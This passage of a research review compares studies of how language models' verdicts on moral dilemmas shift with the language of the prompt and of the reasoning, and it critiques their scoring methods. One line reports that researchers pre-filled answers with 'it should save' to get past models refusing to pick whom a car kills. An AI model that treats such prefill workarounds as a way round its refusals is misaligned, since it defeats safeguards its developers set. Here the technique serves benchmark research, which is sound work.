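One set of dilemmas was originally written in Chinese. If translation were the main cause of low scores, models should have scored best on the Chinese originals, but they scored slightly higher on the Russian translations, at 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models may have been unable to do the task in any language. They had to say whether an action was right or wrong, and guessing would score about 0.5 if the two answers were about equally common.

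Farid and colleagues describe their native dilemmas as collected independently in each language, but they also report how often a model's verdicts on them differ between languages. For English, Spanish and Russian, the rate was 9% to 13%, compared with 18% to 20% between English and either Spanish or Russian on the sets translated from English. If the native dilemmas correspond item by item, the lower rate could mean that translation adds flips, although the tasks also differ. Otherwise, the native rates compare answers to different questions and are not flip rates.

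## What the multilingual dilemma studies found

Researchers have tested language models on moral dilemmas in more than a hundred languages, and nearly all the researchers report that the answers depend on the language. They agree much less about which languages cause problems and whether stronger models do better. Some of the disagreement comes from the models, but much of it comes from how each team defined a good answer.

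### Self-driving cars in 107 languages

The largest set of human answers comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that was bound to kill someone and chose who would die. Each session had 13 randomly generated scenarios, which varied the number of victims, whether they were humans or pets, and traits such as age, sex, fitness and social status. The site gathered about 40 million decisions in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues sorted the countries by their answers into three groups, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern.

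Jin and colleagues based their dilemmas on this experiment and translated them into 107 languages. They wrote 460 scenarios and posed each one in two orders in every language, for a total of 98,440 prompts. Their 19 models, which include GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now dated. The more recent of these models often refused to choose who should die. To get around this, the researchers began the answer themselves, up to the words "it should save", and let the model finish the sentence.

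For each language, they calculated how often a model spared humans over pets, more people over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. Each share is a preference between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means no preference. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six preferences, m, and the human ones, h:

misalignment = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

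The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. When scores were averaged across languages, weighted by number of speakers, only three models scored below 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 on each preference. GPT-4o mini was the furthest from the human answers, mostly because its own were so uniform. For example, it spared humans over animals every time.

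This score penalises a model for consistently siding with the majority. Suppose 55% of people would spare the woman when everything else is equal. A model that always spares her agrees with most people in every case, but its preference is off by 0.45, while one that chooses at random is off by only 0.05. Gender was also the preference that best predicted a model's overall misalignment, with a correlation of 0.87.

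The models' preferences also varied between languages. Jin and colleagues report a spread of 14.7 for the most consistent model, Phi-3.5 MoE, and 24.7 for the least consistent, Gemma 2 9B. If these figures are in percentage points and combine all six preferences, as the formula suggests, each preference in a typical language differs from the model's average by about 6 to 10 points. Rewording would account for some of this variation, since paraphrases often changed the answers of the two Llama 3 models.

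The differences between languages don't match any obvious cultural divisions. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by the preferences of Llama 3.1 70B, English fell in the same group as Finnish and Chinese, and Hungarian in the same group as Kazakh and Uyghur. In another group, which included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, the model sometimes saved animals over humans, which it never did in the other groups. These three language communities share no obvious moral tradition that their neighbours lack, so poor translation or the model's weakness in these languages seems a more likely cause.

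### One model, two opposite results

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, ran the same experiment with fewer languages and better texts. They generated 6,500 scenarios with the Moral Machine website's program, used the site's translations into ten languages, and had native speakers translate the instructions. They tested twelve versions of five model families, again all from before 2025.

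Most of the versions produced nothing usable. All three Llama 2 models refused every prompt, and two Falcon models did not keep to the required answers, "1" or "2". Three more showed no preferences at all. That left Llama 3 in two sizes, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Language affected even this basic step: across all models, 1% of sessions failed in English and 4% in German, but 28% to 38% failed in Russian, Korean, Portuguese and Arabic. (One bad reply spoiled a whole session of 13, so the failure rate for single replies was lower.)

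Each of the four remaining models showed different preferences in different languages, but the languages did not group as they did in the human answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro came closest to the human answers, with a preference for humans over pets and for pedestrians who obeyed the law. Vida and colleagues plotted the differences between the three cultural groups on a standardised scale, which can make a tiny gap look large, and many of the confidence intervals are wide. Their Southern group contained only one language, Spanish.

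Llama 3 70B was among the best-aligned models in Jin and colleagues' study but by far the worst in Vida and colleagues' study. In the second study, it made the opposite choices to people, saving fewer people rather than more, pets rather than humans, people of low status rather than high, and passengers rather than pedestrians.

The results for Llama 3 70B suggest that it may have misread the task. Vida and colleagues express a preference as a gap, so if people spare humans in 80% of choices and pets in 20%, the gap is 0.6. A model that answers at random has a gap of zero on every factor, so its typical error is the typical size of the human gaps. For the three models without preferences, this error was 0.32 to 0.34. A model with exactly the opposite preferences to people would have twice that error, about 0.66. Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.67, and its preferences were about as strong as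 the human ones.

The prompt told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose one of two scenarios, but did not specify whether the choice named the people to hit or the people to save. If Llama 3 70B took it to mean the people to save, its preferences would come out reversed. The prompt that Jin and colleagues used avoided this ambiguity by including the words "it should save". The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since the model showed little preference either way about obeying the law, and nobody has tested it. But Vida and colleagues suspect that wording caused a similar discrepancy. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred to save fewer people in their experiment and more people in an earlier one by Takemoto, who had asked which case was better for autonomous driving.

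An instruction that is ambiguous in English may be clearer in Korean or even more ambiguous in Portuguese. Some of the differences between languages in this experiment could therefore come from how the models interpreted one verb.

The models that answered at random also show how misleading the misalignment score can be. The nine human gaps have a typical size of 0.33, so their squares add up to about 1. On the scale that Jin and colleagues use, each gap is half as large, so the squares add up to about 0.25. A model that tossed a coin would therefore have a misalignment of about 0.5, the square root of that sum, over all nine factors, and no more than that over their six. This estimate is rough because the two teams processed the human data differently, but it would put the coin-tossing model below 0.6, and only three of the 19 models scored below that.

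This undermines one of the paper's more encouraging results. Jin and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's misalignment in a language and the number of people who speak it, and they take this as evidence against inequality between languages. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had a misalignment score of 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Its answers in Luxembourgish were probably closer to random, though it may capture the moral views of Luxembourg better than those of the English-speaking world. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much text a model has seen, since Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but a small share of the web.

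### Tests of moral reasoning

A team based mainly at Microsoft ran two studies on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat 70B. These models date from 2023, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the studies' designs are more informative than the Moral Machine's.

In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s. It builds on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, from self-interest, through loyalty to society's rules, to abstract principles such as justice and individual rights. The respondent reads a dilemma and chooses one course of action, the opposite course, or "can't decide". They then rank the four most important of twelve considerations, each of which belongs to a stage.

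The first choice earns 40 points for its stage, the second 30, the third 20 and the fourth 10. The main result, called the P-score, is the total for the two highest stages. Suppose a model ranks a consideration about justice first, one about the law second, one about universal rights third and one about getting fired fourth. Its P-score is 40 + 20 = 60, because only the considerations about justice and universal rights belong to the two highest stages.

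Khandelwal and colleagues used five of Rest's dilemmas, including the one about Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. They added four newer ones, including one in which a software engineer called Timmy has to choose between fixing a bug that endangers customers' privacy and officiating at his best friend's wedding. The researchers put each dilemma to the models in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, with 48 orderings of the options and considerations.

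All three models had much lower P-scores in Hindi and Swahili than in the other four languages. ChatGPT did no better in Hindi than random ranking. The paper reports the same for Llama 2, but it also says Hindi was left out of that model's tests, so this result is best ignored. GPT-4 had the best scores and the smallest differences between languages.

GPT-4's verdicts were also the most consistent. On some dilemmas, all three models agreed in every language. For instance, they all favoured hiring a minority candidate despite the community's prejudice. But when asked whether students should occupy a university building to protest against the Vietnam War, all three gave answers that varied with the language.

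The P-score has some problems as a measure of moral reasoning. A model may recognise which of twelve statements sounds most principled without having used it to reach a verdict. It may also have read about the Heinz dilemma, which appears in many psychology textbooks, often in English. Critics of Kohlberg have long objected that his theory overrates explicit reasoning and underrates intuition. A model that gave more weight to social rules in Hindi would lose points, even if many Hindi speakers would do the same. That cannot explain ChatGPT's result, though, because random ranking does not reflect any moral outlook.

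The second study avoids this difficulty by telling the model which values to apply. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, gave the same three models dilemmas, each with an ethical policy that settles it. In one dilemma, Monica has done most of the work on a paper and must decide whether to give first authorship to her friend Aisha. A policy can be abstract (put loyalty above objectivity), more specific (put loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality), or fully concrete (put loyalty to Aisha above the norms of scientific publishing). Each of the four dilemmas comes with nine policies and their reverses, making 18 versions.

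The policy determines the answer, which researchers had worked out in advance, so a model that answers differently in Hindi has failed to follow an instruction rather than adapted to Indian culture.

The models mostly followed the policies in English and did almost as well in Russian. Their own biases interfered most often in Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4 followed the policies best and Llama 2 worst. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the failures depended on the dilemma. They conclude that outside English the models are strongly biased towards particular values, and not simply worse at reasoning.

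Four dilemmas are thin evidence for that conclusion. The researchers translated them from English with Google Translate and checked the results by translating them back. If the Hindi word for "objectivity" or "loyalty" was slightly off in one dilemma, it would affect every policy that used the word, and the result would look like a bias specific to that dilemma.

### Everyday judgments, model by model

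Farid and colleagues tested thirteen models, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, both released in 2026. On dilemmas translated from English and scored against English speakers' judgments, the models did best in English on every set, as one would expect. They also scored slightly higher in English than in Chinese on the dilemmas originally written in Chinese, though all the scores there were close to chance.

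The most useful comparison uses UniMoral, the collection of native dilemmas and judgments that Kumar and Jurgens published in 2025. The averages over the thirteen models appear to decline steadily from English to Hindi, but individual models' results are much more erratic.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
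| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (small) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

English was the best language for only five of the thirteen models and tied with Arabic for best in one more. But no model scored below 0.64 in English, while every other language had at least one model at 0.41 or below. Llama 3.3 70B showed no English advantage. With 194 dilemmas per language, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

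Some of the scores, such as 0.13, are too low to reflect moral disagreement, since guessing would score about 0.5 on evenly divided answers. A model could score that low by always giving the rarer answer, if that answer was right about 30% of the time. Formatting errors could also lower the score, because a program had to read the verdicts and some Hindi replies contained no readable verdict. Hindi's average of 0.32 therefore overstates how badly the models judged the dilemmas.

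This weakens the case that the gap arose because the models poorly understood Hindi speakers' moral views, but it doesn't support the idea that the models were adapting to those speakers.

Official language support didn't predict the results either. Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 both support all six languages. Meta lists Hindi but not Arabic as a supported language for Llama 3.1, yet the 8B model scored higher in Arabic than in Hindi.

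In one example of a failure, someone explains that they stopped exercising with their trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. Asked whether this explanation is reasonable, the model answered yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and no in Arabic. Its reason in Arabic was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so continuing with her would be pointless. That is a reason to stop, so it contradicts the model's verdict. Nothing in the model's answer suggests that it was applying Arab norms.

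### Whether the reasoning agrees more than the verdicts

Farid and colleagues argue that the models reason in much the same way in every language, even when their verdicts differ. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate how strongly each of Qwen 3.5 27B's written explanations drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism had the largest share in five languages, at 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, duty-based ethics had the largest share, at 38%. The explanations also followed similar steps in each language, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle.

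There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, the prompts often specified which kind of ethics to use. One Hindi prompt, for example, told the model it was an expert in utilitarian ethics, and a Spanish one instructed it to apply virtue ethics. Giving the same instructions in six languages is bound to make the explanations more alike. Second, the verdicts were compared dilemma by dilemma, while the theories were compared as averages. Two languages can have the same average mix of theories even if the model uses a different theory in each language on every dilemma.

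One expert checked Llama's ratings by rating only 40 explanations, half in English and half in Hindi, and mostly agreed with them. Nobody checked the other four languages.

Other work doesn't clearly support the idea of shared reasoning. Farid and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hossain and Afli, who found that models' explanations differ between languages even on questions about culture. Sun and colleagues found the same for factual questions.

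Farid and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices reflected the speakers' values. The people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas had filled in a questionnaire on moral foundations, so the researchers could check whether, for example, a strong concern for loyalty among the judges went with particular choices by the models. They found no significant link for any foundation in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Concern for fairness had a negative link in English and a positive one in Spanish. With so few dilemmas per language, the test could detect only strong links, but these results give no sign that the models track the values of the people they are talking to.

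Asking the models about their values directly gives a simpler but less reliable picture. According to Farid and colleagues, Aksoy (2025) found that models' scores on the moral foundations varied across eight languages. Farid and colleagues got a similar result with their own questionnaire, but they put it in an appendix because models' answers to psychological questionnaires can change with the wording.

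To see whether models repeat judgments from their training text, Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo 2 32B, a mostly English model, for passages that matched its explanations word for word. Only about 3% of the English text matched, and almost none of the matches were in the verdicts. The matching pages were usually in the language of the answer. For English, the most frequent sources included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making and an online debate about utilitarianism. For Chinese, they included websites that sell help with student essays. The researchers point out that a match doesn't show that a page influenced the verdict, but the matches do give some idea of how uneven the available material is.

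### Newer models

Few of these experiments cover the strongest commercial systems. According to Farid and colleagues, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that language significantly changed how models classified the same scenarios about failing to help someone in ten languages. Li and colleagues' English–Chinese experiment, which separated the language of the story from the language of the reasoning, included Claude Sonnet 4. Its verdicts changed on more than one story in six.

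In a small informal test from March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company were asked to rate topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society, 20 times for each combination of model, topic and language. With Arabic prompts, the ratings for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower, and those for religion were higher. Ratings for democracy, free speech and gender equality barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi.

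The test collected ratings of topics, not verdicts on dilemmas. It covered few topics and languages and did not include a check of the translations. It is still some evidence that the effect has not disappeared. The larger models' ratings varied more between languages than the smaller models' did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Which patterns hold up

The clearest shared finding is that models do worse in languages with little training text. Khandelwal and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Farid and colleagues all found their lowest scores in Hindi, Swahili or Arabic. Jin and colleagues did not find this pattern, but random answers can raise a model's score on their measure, while they lower it on the other three. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the choice of measure, and is weak evidence that trolley problems are a special case.

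Stronger models close some of this gap. GPT-4 was more consistent than ChatGPT and Llama 2 in both of the Microsoft studies, and Qwen 3.5 did much better in Arabic at 27B than at 2B. In Barmettler's test on Swiss votes, GPT-5.4 gave almost the same answers in Romansh as in German. But larger models don't always do better. Gemma 4 did worse in Arabic and Hindi at 26B than in its smallest version, and in Jin and colleagues' study, Llama 3 70B varied between languages about as much as Llama 3 8B.

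A better model should misread Hindi sentences less often, which would remove one cause of verdicts changing between languages. But there is no similar reason to expect it to favor the same side in every language when a dilemma is close. That may be why capable models can score well in every language and still change their verdicts on a substantial share of everyday stories.

English and Spanish verdicts tend to be close. Khandelwal and colleagues found this for all three of their models, and Agarwal and colleagues found similar biases in the two languages. On the dilemmas that Farid and colleagues translated from English, Spanish verdicts disagreed least with the English ones. The Moral Machine's human answers don't predict this, because most Spanish-speaking countries belong to the Southern group and most English-speaking ones to the Western group. Similar vocabulary or training text might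 explain it better than shared values.

Results for Russian varied by model and task. In the study by Khandelwal and colleagues, Russian was the language in which GPT-4's and Llama 2's verdicts differed most from their English ones, while ChatGPT's Russian and English verdicts were quite close. When the same models had a policy to follow, Russian was among their best languages. A finding about how a model judges in Russian may therefore apply only to that model and that task.

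Changing the language of the prompt changed the models' answers to dilemmas, but none of these studies found that it reliably moved the answers towards the views of the people who speak that language. Vida and colleagues had expected it to, because the models had learned each language from texts written by its speakers, and they describe the negative result as their most surprising. Surveys of values test the same idea with more countries and more questions.

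## Language of the question and language of the reasoning

When someone translates a dilemma into Chinese and asks a model for a verdict, the model reads the story in Chinese and may also reason in Chinese. A different verdict could mean that the model interpreted the story differently, or that it interpreted the story the same way but weighed it differently when reasoning in Chinese. Comparing an all-English run with an all-Chinese run can't separate these explanations, because the input language and the reasoning language change together.

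If the reasoning language causes the inconsistency, a developer could have the model reason in one fixed language and translate only the final answer. That would not help a model that misreads the Chinese story.

### Four conditions instead of two

Li and colleagues added the two mismatched combinations, so each model judged each dilemma in four conditions. The table shows how often Baidu's Ernie 4.5 ruled against the person posting on the Chinese dilemmas.

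| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 45.1% | 29.1% |
| Chinese story | 43.6% | 31.5% |

Moving along a row changes only the reasoning language, and moving down a column changes only the input language. Let Y(s, r) be the share of harsh verdicts when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r, with E for English and C for Chinese. The two effects are

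reasoning effect = ½ ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| )

input effect = ½ ( |Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)| )

Ernie's reasoning effect is (16.0 + 12.1) / 2, or about 14 percentage points, and its input effect is (1.5 + 2.4) / 2, or about 2 points. The formulas use absolute values, so they measure how far the rate of harsh verdicts moves but not in which direction.

Li and colleagues set the reasoning language by telling the model it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thinks only in that language. They ran the Reddit and Chinese stories on thirteen models, all from 2025. Nine completed all four conditions. The other four ran only in the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not write their reasoning in Chinese, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick don't write out separate reasoning.

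### How far the verdicts moved

Most models were more lenient in Chinese. On the Reddit stories, the thirteen models ruled against the person posting 39.6% of the time on average in English and 33.7% in Chinese, while Reddit's readers did so 53.6% of the time. Nine models were more lenient in Chinese and four were harsher, with changes ranging from a 24-point drop for Ernie to a 9.5-point rise for Gemini. On the Chinese stories, the average fell from 32.6% in English to 28.9% in Chinese, and only Nvidia's small Nemotron model was harsher in Chinese.

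Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the input language. In their four-way design, switching the reasoning language changed the rate of harsh verdicts on the Reddit stories by an average of 7.16 points, compared with 3.46 for switching the input language. On the Chinese stories, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34.

The published rates for each model don't reproduce those averages. Applying the formulas to them gives 11.3 points for the reasoning language and 7.2 for the question language on the Reddit stories (a ratio of 1.6), and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones (a ratio of 3.0). The reasoning language has the larger figure on both sets, but "about twice" is only a rough summary.

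Some of the Reddit figures also look wrong. Grok 4's rate on English stories supposedly rose from 34.4% to 53.6% when it reasoned in Chinese. But Li and colleagues report that switching the reasoning language changed only 12.0% of its verdicts, which can't move the rate by 19 points. Discarded replies are unlikely to account for the gap. When they repeated the experiment with Google's translations, Grok's overall reasoning effect was 2.8 points, so the shift on English stories can't have been more than about 5.5. Those stories needed no translation, so the new translations shouldn't have changed their result. The Reddit rates for GPT-OSS and GLM-4.6 conflict with the repeat run in the same way.

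The figures for the Chinese stories have no such conflicts. The first two columns below give the results of applying the formulas to the published rates, and the last two show how many verdicts changed when only one of the two languages changed.

| Model | Reasoning effect (points) | Input effect (points) | Flips from reasoning language | Flips from input language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 14.1 | 2.0 | 24.1% | 22.4% |
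| Nemotron | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| GLM | 7.2 | 1.9 | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Grok | 5.6 | 2.6 | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 5.4 | 1.4 | 7.7% | 13.2% |
| Magistral | 4.6 | 1.7 | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| Claude | 3.6 | 1.2 | 10.1% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek | 3.6 | 1.2 | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen | 3.4 | 1.4 | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Average | 6.2 | 2.0 | 13.1% | 16.1% |

On these stories, the reasoning effect was larger than the input effect for all nine models, although its size varied fourfold. Results were less uniform in the repeat run on the Reddit stories. Ernie's reasoning effect was 27.9 points, and DeepSeek's and Nemotron's were also well above their input effects. The two effects were nearly equal for GLM, GPT-OSS, Grok and Qwen, and Claude's input effect was larger than its reasoning effect. The average ratio of reasoning effect to input effect was 2.3, but no model's ratio was close to that. Without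 Ernie, the average effects were 4.9 points for reasoning and 2.9 for input.

### Why counting flips gives a different answer

The last two columns of the table seem to contradict the first two. Switching the input language barely changed the rate of harsh verdicts, but for seven of the nine models it reversed more verdicts than switching the reasoning language did. On the Reddit stories, each switch reversed about 18% of verdicts.

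Both results can hold because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the rate. Claude changed its verdict on 17.1% of the Chinese stories when the input language changed, but about 9% moved one way and 8% the other. When the reasoning language changed, only about 10% flipped, but roughly 7% became milder and 3% harsher. Li and colleagues found the same imbalance in 13,017 pairs of verdicts on the Reddit set that differed only in reasoning language. Of these, 19.3% flipped, and about two-thirds of the flips were towards leniency when the model reasoned in Chinese, for a net shift of about 7 points.

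The reasoning language pushes verdicts in a fairly consistent direction, while the input language changes at least as many verdicts without favouring either side. Some of those undirected changes may have little to do with language. On the Reddit stories, Nemotron changed about 23% of its verdicts whether the input language, the reasoning language or both changed. If the two languages were separate causes, changing both should have reversed more verdicts than changing either one. The equal rates are what we would expect if Nemotron found some cases close enough that any change to the prompt could flip its verdict.

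Li and colleagues also infer that many unstable stories flip under either change alone, and estimate their share at 50% on the Reddit set and 41% on the Chinese one. These percentages are rough because they assume that every story that flips under at least one change also flips between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, but the two changes can cancel each other out.

Li and colleagues ran no paraphrase control, so their flip counts may include random reversals. Those reversals mostly cancel out over hundreds of stories, so the net shifts are better evidence of a language effect than the flip counts.

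### Same priorities, different severity

A model that is milder in Chinese might care about different things in Chinese, or it might care about the same things and demand more before it blames anyone. To find out, Li and colleagues fitted an equation to each model's verdicts in each condition:

log-odds of a harsh verdict = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₇f₇

Each f is a score from −2 to 2 for how strongly one moral concern guides the person posting. Li and colleagues use seven concerns rather than six because they split authority into family authority and institutional authority, after noticing that the Reddit stories are mostly about the first and the Chinese ones mostly about the second. The coefficients β₁ to β₇ measure how much each concern affects the model's verdict. For example, Claude's coefficient for care is about −1 in all four conditions on the Reddit stories, so each extra point of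 care on the poster's side cuts the odds of a harsh verdict by nearly two-thirds. The intercept, β₀, measures the model's general severity.

On the Reddit stories, Ernie's intercept fell from 0.218 in the all-English condition to −0.939 in the all-Chinese one. For a story that scores zero on every concern, this lowers the chance of a harsh verdict from 55% to 28%. The order of a model's coefficients changed much less. The rank correlation between conditions, where 1 means an identical order, averaged 0.88 and never fell below 0.82. The intercept changed about twice as much with the reasoning language as with the input language. Li and colleagues call the intercept shift "calibration drift" and suggest that adjusting a threshold would be easier than retraining a model's values.

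In their conclusion, however, they write that the reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks" on identical facts. Their evidence is three stories. In one, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a secret daughter. In English, the model blamed her for violating his privacy, but in Chinese it excused her because she had acted out of concern for family truth and responsibility. In another, a forum moderator deletes every controversial thread. The model condemned this as censorship in English and approved of it as keeping order in Chinese.

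Li and colleagues chose these cases, which do look like different frameworks, because the verdict flipped and the moral scores shifted a lot. All three compare the all-English condition with the all-Chinese one, so they can't show that the reasoning language was responsible. The paternity-test case does show this, since the verdict followed the reasoning language in all four conditions. The equation covers every story, so it is better evidence of what usually happens.

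The correlation of 0.88 still doesn't establish that only severity changes. A high correlation is fairly easy to reach when there are only seven coefficients to rank and care is far ahead of purity and family authority in every model. Nobody measured how well the order holds between two halves of the English stories, which would give a baseline for judging 0.88. If a model only became more lenient, its flips should all be towards milder verdicts, but a third of the flips in the paired comparison were towards harsher ones. Some of these come from models that became harsher overall. The rest are either noise or a real change in how the model weighs a particular story.

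The stable rankings are consistent with Farid and colleagues' claim that moral reasoning differs less between languages than verdicts do. Both the rankings and the claim are based on averages.

### Other explanations

The strongest reason for doubt is that some models did not reason in the language they were told to use. When asked to reason in English about a Chinese story, Claude always did so, and five other models did at least 94% of the time. DeepSeek complied 74% of the time and Grok 73%. Ernie did so for 37% of the Reddit stories and none of the Chinese ones. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the effects separately for the six compliant models and the other three. For the six, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect 3.5, a ratio of about 1.5. For the other three, the reasoning effect was 10.7 points and the input effect 3.1.

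On Chinese stories from the Chinese set, Ernie wrote its reasoning in Chinese whichever language it was told to use, yet it gave harsh verdicts 43.6% of the time when told it was an English speaker and 31.5% when told it was a Chinese speaker. The reasoning language never changed, so it can't explain the 12-point difference, and the instruction itself must have had some effect.

That instruction assigns an identity as well as a language. A model told that it is a native Chinese speaker may produce the verdict it associates with such a person. Li and colleagues tested this on 30 stories by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. Those reductions are about four stories for Ernie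 and one each for Qwen and Claude, too few to show whether an instruction can remove the effect or how much of it comes from the assigned identity.

Another possibility is that the Chinese reasoning reflects less deliberation. Across eight models, it had about a quarter as many characters as the English, and Li and colleagues found that lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. But a faithful Chinese translation of the English reasoning would also be about a quarter as long, because an English word takes about six characters, counting the space, and its Chinese translation usually takes one or two. Comparing the number of arguments would be a fairer test.

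If the amount of reasoning differs between languages, models' judgments could differ too. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that models consistently express stronger self-enhancement values (such as achievement) and conservation values (such as tradition) when they reason first than when they answer directly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that one model's reasoning on cultural questions differed in length between English and Chinese.

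Li and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasoning explained the effect. Where the English and Chinese reasoning were most alike, 14.5% of verdicts still flipped, compared with 19.3% overall. The rate fell to 2.9% only when they also required the models' short explanations of their verdicts to be alike. That requirement is close to circular, since similar explanations will seldom justify opposite verdicts. The written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that models make key decisions in an internal space closest to English, whatever language they are reading or writing.

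### Beyond English and Chinese

Because Li and colleagues tested only one pair of languages, they can't tell whether Chinese makes models lenient, whether any language other than English would, or whether having the story and the reasoning in different languages has its own effect. The design extends easily to more languages. With English as the reference, each added language needs three more conditions, so six languages need 16 conditions instead of the full 36. Other researchers have varied the reasoning language, but mostly on questions with a right answer, where they measured accuracy and not leniency.

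The closest test on moral questions is in *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which uses long dilemmas in English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Hindi and Malay. The model has to decide from the point of view of a described character, whose values determine whether the right answer is yes, no or ambiguous. By default, Qwen3-4B reasoned in the user's language on the English and Chinese dilemmas but almost never on the others. Lee and colleagues then made it reason in the user's language by starting its reasoning with a word in that language, such as "Primero" in Spanish, which doesn't assign the model an identity.

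Forcing the model to reason in the user's language lowered its average score by 2.2 points out of 100. After further training on reasoning in all six languages, it still reasoned in the user's language but scored about 2 points higher than the original model had without that requirement. The loss is therefore more likely to have come from too little practice reasoning in those languages than from the languages themselves. This also complicates earlier multilingual studies. If a study did not record the reasoning language, an apparent difference between Chinese and Hindi verdicts might partly be a difference between reasoning in Chinese and reasoning in English.

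In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) took a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained further on a large amount of Japanese text and trained it to reason entirely in Japanese. Its score on 3,992 everyday moral scenarios from Japan fell from 88.3% to 86.7%, and its score on American, Canadian and British scenarios translated into Japanese fell from 75.9% to 72.2%. Jinnai suspects that the model lost some of its social judgment because the reasoning training was mostly on mathematics and code, so the drop may have little to do with Japanese. The original Qwen3-8B, without the additional Japanese text, scored only 70.8% on the scenarios from Japan. Training on text in a language may therefore matter much more than reasoning in that language.

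The only legal test is small. *ALARB* (2025) had models reason in English about a sample of 100 court cases written in Arabic, and Gemma 3 12B predicted clearly more verdicts correctly when it did so. Knowledge tests also show an advantage for reasoning in English. In *Language Matters* (2025), four models averaged 83.8% on Spanish exam questions when they reasoned in English and 78.7% when they reasoned in Spanish. The gap was much wider in Swahili, at 48.8% against 35.3%.

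Compliance with the requested reasoning language is also a problem. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) includes a test that paired German with Telugu, in which 77% of the reasoning was in English rather than either language.

Reasoning in English can also cause errors. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) finds that models generally reason better in English, but that they sometimes mistranslate the question and then reason correctly about the wrong thing. For questions about a particular culture, reasoning in English can be worse. *x1* (2026) trains models to think in the language associated with the culture. These models recalled fewer cultural facts than the original models but got more of them right, an improvement of roughly 6 to 8 points. A dilemma about who should pay for a wedding depends on such facts, so a model that always reasons in English could be more consistent across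 languages and still give worse advice.

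## How people judge in a foreign language

People who speak two languages also judge some dilemmas differently depending on which they are using. Psychologists call this the foreign-language effect, and several multilingual studies of models cite it as background. It is the obvious human comparison for a model that changes its verdicts in Chinese, but whether the comparison is fair depends on how large the effect is, what causes it and how reliably it appears.

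### The footbridge experiments

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used two versions of the trolley problem. In the standard switch version, someone can divert the tram. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, but most people will divert the tram and few will push the man.

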